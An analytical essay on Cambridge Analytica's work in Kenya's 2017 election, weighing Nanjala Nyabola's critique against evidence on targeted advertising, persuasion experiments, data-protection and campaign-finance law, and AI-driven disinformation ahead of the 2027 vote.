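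The number of profiles also matters, and their article does not give it. If a targeted advert reached one user in ten, and the researchers had ten profiles that behaved like typical users, there would be a 35 percent chance that none of them received it. With thirty profiles, the chance would fall to 4 percent.

A full record of the adverts would be more useful than either kind of evidence. For Kenya's 2022 election, Kitili and colleagues collected 3,319 adverts from Facebook's public archive, which gives the age range, gender and region of the people who saw each one. The archive does not show which criteria the advertisers chose, so the researchers inferred the targeting from the audience. No comparable collection of the 2017 adverts is publicly known.

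The Facebook test could not have detected the text messages. These used individual voters' details, which supports Nyabola's privacy objection. But texts can include each voter's name and polling station and still carry the same political argument. The clearest case of unequal treatment is the registration drive in Nyeri, where chiefs pursued unregistered people because of where they came from.

A message can also divide people when everyone sees it. Joseph Nasongo, a commissioner at the state body that monitors hate speech, told Privacy International that when a campaign uses coded language, communities "know exactly what someone is saying". The claim about removing "whole tribes" named no group, but it alluded to a remark by Odinga that people could take as a threat to the Kikuyu, most of whom supported Jubilee. A Kikuyu voter and an Odinga supporter could therefore understand the same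 video very differently.

### Could the messages have decided the election?

Voice of America, the US-funded broadcaster, reported on both Cambridge Analytica and Odinga's consultants, Aristotle, and called the foreign firms' exact impact on the August election "impossible to gauge". Lynch, Willis and Cheeseman go further and argue that Cambridge Analytica's influence was greatly exaggerated.

One of their reasons is that most Kenyans were not on Facebook. Nyabola says it had 5 million users in 2017, when there were more than 19 million registered voters. She thinks this limited reach may have saved the country from something worse. Radio reached many more people. Nyabola told Roberts that 78 percent of households had a radio, and surveys cited in The Conversation found that radio was still the main source of information and that Kenyans were highly sceptical of social media.

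Lynch, Willis and Cheeseman also think that messages matter less in Kenya than ethnic loyalty and patronage. Candidates attend funerals and give money to the bereaved, contribute to church buildings and pay poor children's school fees. Voters take this as a sign that a politician will remember them after the election, and a candidate who doesn't do it will lose regardless of advertising. Kenyan politicians also didn't need foreigners to teach them how to frighten people. In 2007, Odinga's rivals handed out flyers showing his head on the body of Idi Amin, the former Ugandan dictator.

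Judging by the official results, the adverts would have needed a large effect to decide the August 2017 election. Kenyatta led by about 1.44 million votes, so more than 720,000 people would have had to switch to Odinga to reverse the result. That is about 14 percent of the 5 million Facebook users, even if all of them voted. In 2013 a small effect could have forced a second round, which Kenyatta avoided by only about 8,000 votes, but SCL did not yet have its Facebook method.

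Vito Laterza, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, argues in *Cambridge Analytica, African Elections and Western Double Standards* that a small group can be decisive, because Facebook users influence their families and communities and a campaign may need to win over only a few swing voters. He also points out that Turnbull did not mention targeted adverts when he described the firm's Kenyan work, so a test that found none is weak evidence about the firm's surveys and advice. These are fair objections to relying on the Facebook test alone, but Laterza does not show that Kenya had enough undecided voters in 2017, or that the firm influenced them.

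Experiments published since 2025 give a better idea of how much personalisation adds. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), people in Britain discussed political issues with AI chatbots. Personalising the conversation moved their views by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64). Telling the chatbot to provide new information added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction, about five times the gain from personalisation, and brought the total effect to 10.6 points.

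A message can also persuade people without being personalised. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an American experiment in which AI-written messages about policies, the same for every reader, moved views by an average of 9.74 points. The two studies used different designs, so their results are not directly comparable.

Other research is more favourable to tailored messages. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises work by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages, including political appeals, to people's personalities or political views. These messages had more influence than generic ones, but the measures included how persuasive people found a message and how much they would pay or donate, which are not the same as how they would vote. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised charity appeals raised more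 money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A Kenyan campaign that guessed voters' ethnicity from their names would have run the same risk when it guessed wrong.

These results make it unlikely that personalised adverts decided the August 2017 vote. Even on the generous assumption that a gain of 0.43 points on an opinion scale meant that 0.43 percent of people changed their vote, that would be about 21,500 of 5 million Facebook users, or 3 percent of the number needed to reverse Kenyatta's lead. The British participants also discussed issues with a chatbot that could answer them, which is a better opportunity for persuasion than a short advert about a politician voters already knew well. However, the experiments did not test appeals to fear of ethnic violence in a country that had recently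 experienced it, and they cannot rule out a larger effect on whether frightened people voted at all.

### Harm without changed votes

Nyabola's later argument, in a January 2020 Al Jazeera essay, depends less on the power of targeted adverts. A senior Facebook executive had dismissed Cambridge Analytica's psychological methods as "snake oil". Nyabola accepts that the methods may not have changed individual opinions, but thinks he missed the point because the firm's surveys and messaging helped a party that already had great influence over the media and the electoral commission (IEBC). She believes the combination damaged the election.

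This version of the argument is more plausible than the claim that Facebook adverts won the election, but harder to test. Testing it would require tracing a survey finding into a message and then into the news, which nobody has done. As an example of influence over the IEBC, Nyabola cites its decision to let a candidate for governor of Nairobi stand even though he may have escaped from prison. That raises questions about the IEBC's independence but has no connection with voter data or consultants.

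Nyabola also counts fear and distrust as harm, whether or not they change any votes. Her friend's fear was real even if the friend had always intended to vote for Kenyatta. Mutung'u makes a similar point about The Real Raila, saying that Kenya has "so many things that are like open wounds" and that such extreme videos deepen its divisions. An experiment that measures only changes of opinion would not capture this harm. But nobody measured how much the adverts increased fear in 2017, and Kenyans had other reasons to distrust the election, including Msando's murder and the IEBC's refusal to open its servers.

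Nyabola's argument is weaker when she uses deaths to measure the campaigns' effect, because nobody has linked the killings to the adverts or the texts. In her 2018 essay she cites more than 100 deaths in election-related violence as the most accessible measure. Privacy International, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that at least 33 people died in Nairobi alone after the August vote, most of them as a result of police action. Purdon's toll of 33 for the whole election is therefore probably too low.

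## Missing rules, foreign firms and Nyabola's remedies

If consultants can do harm without changing votes, it matters who could have stopped them or held them accountable. In her March 2018 essay for Al Jazeera, Nyabola divides the scandal into three issues, each broader than the last: privacy and data, foreign interference in a country's politics, and whether the business is moral at all.

### The three rings

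Nyabola's first ring starts with Kogan's Facebook app, which took data on users' friends without their consent. Facebook's design let app developers do this until 2014. Nyabola says British privacy law prohibited such indirect collection, the United States had no single law against it, and Kenyans were "at the mercy of their own discernment".

British law may have offered Kenyans more protection than she suggests, because it covered data that a company handled in Britain, wherever the person lived. In January 2019 a British court fined SCL Elections, one of the group's companies, £15,000 for ignoring an order to show an American academic the data it held on him. A Kenyan could have made the same request if SCL had kept their name with their survey answers, though few people would think to ask a London company about an interview they gave at home.

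The second issue is the firm's conduct as a political consultancy. In Channel 4's secret recordings, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, offered to bribe and entrap a client's opponents. Nyabola concludes that the company "routinely violated" British and European bribery law. The Bribery Act 2010 makes it a crime for a British company to bribe a foreign official, but a sales boast to an undercover reporter does not prove that anyone paid a bribe, and Nyabola cites no bribe in Kenya.

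She thinks that bribery was probably illegal in Kenya too, but that data mining, strictly speaking, was not. Kenya's rules on foreign money did not help either. The law bans donations from foreign governments but lets foreign bodies give parties "technical assistance", according to International IDEA's *Political Finance Database*. A ban on donations would not have applied anyway, because Jubilee was paying SCL.

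In the third ring, Nyabola asks whether a British company should be able to fly into a tense election, influence it for profit and leave others with the consequences. She describes neighbourhoods that emptied in 2017 because people feared ethnic violence, and friendships that did not recover. She writes, "None of this is illegal per se, but it is deeply immoral."

In January 2020, Nyabola came to a similar view of the leaked company documents. Nothing in the Kenyan documents appeared illegal to her, but she considered much of their content unethical, above all that a foreign company had collected so much data with little oversight. She contrasts this with Trinidad and Tobago. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, writes that the government there gave the firm census data with people's identities restored, and that he could watch from London what someone was looking at on their computer.

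The Kenyan documents mostly describe surveys, branding and party organisation, which are lawful in most democracies. Nyabola objects on ethical grounds to the secrecy and lack of supervision, whether or not anyone broke a law. Her finding that nothing was illegal is less certain, because a company is unlikely to describe a crime in a sales proposal.

### Plenty of data, few rules

Kenya's 2010 constitution includes a right to privacy, which protects people from having to reveal private information unnecessarily. But in 2017 the country had no data protection law to turn that right into rules for campaigns, and no data regulator to enforce them. A voter who wanted to know how a candidate had obtained their phone number had no obvious place to complain except the courts.

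The state held identity card records and the details that every Kenyan must give to register a mobile phone. Grace Mutung'u told Snopes (2017), an American fact-checking site, that this set Kenya apart from countries where consultants had to gather data from people's online activity. "The government owns the data; it does not need to mine it," she said. She also pointed to a drive that Kenyatta's coalition ran in its strongholds in January 2017, during which more than 238,000 voters registered. That is about a sixth of Kenyatta's official lead in August, but some of these voters would have registered anyway and not all will have voted for him.

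Nyabola gives an example of how carelessly the state looked after such data. In late 2017 the Treasury could not identify the private company collecting payments for e-Citizen, the government website Kenyans use to get a driving licence or register a business.

The rules on political messages dealt mainly with content. In July 2017 the communications regulator and the commission that monitors hate speech issued guidelines against hate speech and incitement in bulk texts and on social media. The guidelines did little about the personal data used to send those texts. No clear rule required online adverts to name who had paid for them, so the makers of The Real Raila could sign it as "young Kenyans". Hate speech was already a crime, so it is not safe to describe every 2017 advert as "not illegal", but prosecutors would first have had to find out who was responsible.

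### Is "digital colonialism" the right name?

The Conversation suggests that Nyabola's term for foreign firms that profit from a country without answering for the harm may fit Cambridge Analytica's work in Kenya and Nigeria. Nyabola compares the firm to the British East Africa Company, which she says set African groups against one another to make them easier to control.

One difficulty with the comparison is that Kenyatta's and Odinga's camps both chose to hire foreign firms, and Kenyan politicians had produced ethnic smears in 2007 without foreign help.

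Nyabola accepts most of this. In her 2018 essay on election manipulation, she says that nothing the firms did absolves the African leaders who hired them, that the companies "heighten rhetoric that already exists", and that it was not a foreign company that delivered a faulty election. She holds both clients and firms responsible. She also treats Cambridge Analytica as part of an older trade in which foreign firms work for African leaders. A lobbying firm led by Paul Manafort, later a consultant to Donald Trump's campaign, worked for authoritarian governments in Kenya, Nigeria and Zaire. It also promoted the Angolan guerrilla leader Jonas Savimbi in Washington, work that Nyabola says prolonged Angola's civil war.

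Her answer is sound on blame, since a client's request does not excuse the person who carries it out. But it weakens the charge of "colonialism", because Kenyatta's party was buying a service for its own purposes and could have bought it elsewhere. Still, SCL did make money from Kenyan politics and keep its survey results abroad. The case is weakest on harm, because nobody has shown how the firm's work affected voters.

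The term "digital colonialism" may suit Facebook better than SCL. *Kenyan independence* (Queffurus, 2021), a blog post for the British law firm Leigh Day, links digital colonialism to companies that extract data from their users. A Kenyan party can dismiss a consultant such as SCL, but it cannot easily campaign without platforms whose owners set the rules in California.

### Restrict the platforms, not their users

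As the scandal broke in March 2018, a Kenyan member of parliament suggested closer oversight of what people did on social media. Nyabola thought the law should instead restrict what companies do with people's information. In her view, people may share whatever they like if they understand the consequences and consent. She would set stricter limits on using data to influence politics than on using it to sell things. She reasoned that a person's bank balance limits what an advert can persuade them to buy, but nothing similar limits how far it can change their political opinions, and that change may take years to undo.

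Parliament was then debating a cybercrime bill. Nyabola complained that its data protection clauses were ill-defined and had at least four major exceptions, including one for national security. Under the resulting 2018 act, internet users can be imprisoned for up to ten years for publishing false information, according to *Freedom on the Net 2020*, a survey by the American democracy group Freedom House. A High Court judge ruled in February 2020 that this provision did not violate free expression, and the authorities arrested many bloggers and social media users, some over posts about Covid-19.

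The Data Protection Act of 2019 is much closer to what Nyabola wanted. It applies to parties as well as companies and created a data commissioner who can investigate complaints. But in June 2021 many Kenyans found on a government website that parties had enrolled them as members without asking. In *AI-fuelled campaigns*, a September 2026 article in The Standard, Murumba reports that parties are increasingly using voter information to personalise messages made with AI.

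The law also has to work alongside an open voter register. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the IEBC must keep the register available for public inspection at all times so that people can correct their details. Public inspection helps to expose "ghost voters", people who are on the list but do not exist. It also helps campaigns find out where their supporters vote. The commissioner could keep the register public but forbid campaigns to use it for unsolicited texts. To enforce that ban, someone would have to trace a text to its source, which researchers were unable to do in 2017.

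### Limit what parties spend

Nyabola also wanted governments to enforce limits on party spending, which would leave less money for consultants. Kenya's 2013 *Election Campaign Financing Act*, whose official text Kenya Law publishes, already made the IEBC responsible for setting and enforcing spending limits for candidates. No Kenyan election has yet taken place under such limits.

| Election | Limit per presidential candidate | What happened |
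|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.2bn shillings | Parliament suspended the law |
| 2022 | About 4.4bn shillings | Parliament rejected the rules and the IEBC withdrew the limits |
| 2027 | About 6.1bn shillings | In force from August 2026, but under challenge in court |

The Standard's *IEBC caps spending for aspirants in polls* reports the first limit. In 2021 Parliament said it objected because the IEBC had published its rules without seeking approval, according to Brookings' *Building resilient democracies* (2026), while critics thought politicians were protecting their sources of money. The Standard's *IEBC revokes election campaign spending limits* describes lawmakers as "cornering" the commission. Civil society groups went to court, and the High Court ruled that the limits need public participation but not Parliament's approval. The IEBC published new limits on 7 August 2026, two days before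 the legal deadline.

A spending limit would probably not have kept Cambridge Analytica out of the 2017 election. At 100 shillings to the dollar, the limit of 5.2 billion shillings was $52 million, almost nine times the $6 million that Jubilee reportedly paid. Mitullah, Otele and Kanyinga (2026), in *Kenya’s 2027 elections*, put spending on a 2017 presidential campaign at nearly $39 million. That is far above the $5 million estimate Nyabola has cited, but still within the limit.

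Disclosure would have been more useful. Kamau (2026), in *IEBC Sets New Rules for Campaign Money Ahead of 2027 General Election*, reports that anyone who spends more than a million shillings must now give the IEBC an audited account. Parties and candidates must also name the outside people and groups who plan to campaign for them. If Harris Media made its adverts for Jubilee, a rule like this would have required the party to name the agency.

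But the new rules cover only the period from six months before the vote to two weeks after it. The leaked documents record one payment from Jubilee to SCL, which ended in April 2016, 16 months before the August 2017 election. For the 2027 election, the period starts on 10 February. In November 2026, Guyo Chepe Turi of the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, wrote that politicians were already campaigning nationwide despite a court ruling against campaigning before 29 May 2027. Supporters of rival camps had clashed and attacked hotels suspected of hosting opponents.

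Whether the limits cover online campaigning is also disputed. Khusoko (2026), a Kenyan business site, reports that they include advertising. The petitioner in a lawsuit described in The Standard's *IEBC sued over 2027 campaign finance regulations* argues that the rules "exclude digital campaign expenditure" and do not require anyone to find out who is really behind a donation. If the petitioner is right, a party could spend without limit on digital campaigns, the kind that worried Nyabola most.

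The IEBC has asked for an explicit ban on foreign donations, according to the Parliament of Kenya, but this would not stop a party from paying a foreign consultant. A candidate who overspends and does not report it faces a fine of up to 2 million shillings, about 0.03 percent of the presidential spending limit, or up to five years in prison. Prison would be a far greater deterrent than the fine if a court ever imposed it. Mitullah and colleagues doubt that politicians will comply without credible enforcement.

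### Make the companies answer for their work

Nyabola cites Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm, as an example of a company held accountable in its home country. It had stirred up racial tension in South Africa to distract from questions about corruption under President Jacob Zuma. South Africa's opposition complained to the British industry's trade association, which expelled Bell Pottinger, and the firm closed in 2017.

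This worked because South Africa had an opposition party with a grievance and evidence of who had run the campaign. In Kenya, the party that knew most about Cambridge Analytica's work had paid for it. In Britain, Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running companies in 2020. The authorities said the ban was for letting SCL companies offer potentially unethical services, including bribery stings and anonymous political campaigns. It did not establish what the companies had done in Kenya or give Kenyans any compensation.

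Nyabola told Tony Roberts in their interview that Germany had made Facebook moderate German content inside the country and made Twitter hide Nazi imagery from German users. She concluded that "these tech companies are not immovable", but admitted that she did not know how African governments could win the same protection. Germany had more to bargain with than Kenya because it had a rich advertising market and, from 2017, a law that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts.

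A stronger Kenyan government could also misuse its influence. In the same interview, Nyabola warned of a "panopticon", a system of constant surveillance, run by a government with no interest in its citizens. Officials who arrest bloggers over false information might press Facebook to remove criticism as readily as incitement. Bargaining with Facebook as Germany did would help Kenyans only if courts or an independent regulator could check the government's requests.

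The courts may offer another remedy. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case against Meta, Facebook's owner, over killings in Ethiopia. One of the people suing says Facebook spread posts that led to his father's murder. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was to blame, but it partly answers Nyabola's question about who could hold a Western company culpable for a death abroad, at least where the company is a platform and people can trace the posts.

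### Influencers for hire in 2022

By the presidential election of August 2022, which Ruto narrowly won against Odinga, Kenyans themselves were selling much of the online persuasion. ISS's *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections* describes how influencers who normally promoted products turned to politics for the campaign. One group, the Hustler Nation Intelligence Bureau, took its name from Ruto's slogan and urged its followers to name and shame supposed enemies of the state.

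People running paid campaigns had also learned to make them look spontaneous. Global Voices quotes the blogger Cyprian Nyakundi as saying that accounts needed their own internet addresses, original posts and different locations to avoid being flagged as bots. Mozilla, the American internet foundation, found more than 130 TikTok videos containing political misinformation about the election, with a reach of over 4 million. Other fabrications included newspaper front pages and a party manifesto. Radio Generation, a Kenyan station, cites an investigation by the news agency AFP which found that parties and candidates had hired prominent influencers in Kenya and Nigeria to spread false stories.

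CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, calls Kenyan political disinformation a "sophisticated commercial enterprise". The growth of this local trade weakens the colonial part of Nyabola's argument, because parties could now buy deception from Kenyans, but it strengthens her case for regulating platforms and party money. However, a candidate who pays an influencer directly can avoid appearing in Facebook's public archive of adverts.

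### Before the August 2027 election

Kenya's next general election is on 10 August 2027. *KICTANet Report Warns of Digital Governance Gaps* (Ngugi, 2026) summarises a report by KICTANet, the technology policy network. KICTANet says Kenya's campaign rules were written for rallies, billboards and broadcasting, and are poorly suited to short videos and WhatsApp groups. Like Nyabola, KICTANet opposes relying on criminal penalties. It wants clear rules for influencers that respect people's rights.

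The government itself plans to hire 30 influencers. TechCabal's *Why Kenya plans to spend $775K on 30 influencers* (2026) reports that the information ministry intends to spend 100 million shillings a year spreading the government's message before the election. The influencers would receive quarterly retainers of 50,000 or 100,000 shillings, which come to only 8 million a year, so most of the budget must be for something else. Ruto could benefit from this publicity without his campaign paying for it. Capital FM reported in November 2026 that the IEBC is also working with online creators, but for voter education. Followers may find it hard to tell the two kinds of work apart unless influencers say who is paying them.

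AI has made false material easier to produce. The Eastleigh Voice's *How artificial intelligence deepfakes, disinformation could shape Kenya’s 2027 elections* describes an AI-made video in which David Mugonyi, head of the communications regulator, appears to defend a media shutdown during the protests of 25 June 2025 and call himself an enemy of the press. Paid disinformation is becoming better organised and harder to regulate, according to a study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported in The Star by Kibii (2026). According to CIPESA's *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*, Kenya has "scant measures" against AI-made election misinformation, and regulators lack the skills to audit advanced systems.

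In November 2025 Amnesty International called Kenya an emerging "testing ground" for political manipulation with AI, according to The Brief (2025), a Kenyan news site. The phrase resembles Nyabola's claim about Cambridge Analytica. Amnesty's warning is about what political actors and contractors are doing to Kenyans, so it applies whether or not anyone later uses the same methods elsewhere.

Foreign consultants may be back as well. Insiders in Kenya's political camps told Nation that several top politicians had hired international specialists in AI campaigning, though the newspaper does not identify the firms. It also reports that the tools are available locally and cost less than Cambridge Analytica's services did. A candidate in 2027 could therefore have Kenyan staff match a list of voters to thousands of different messages, with no foreign firm to expel or sue. Rules on how parties obtain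 and use personal data would still apply.
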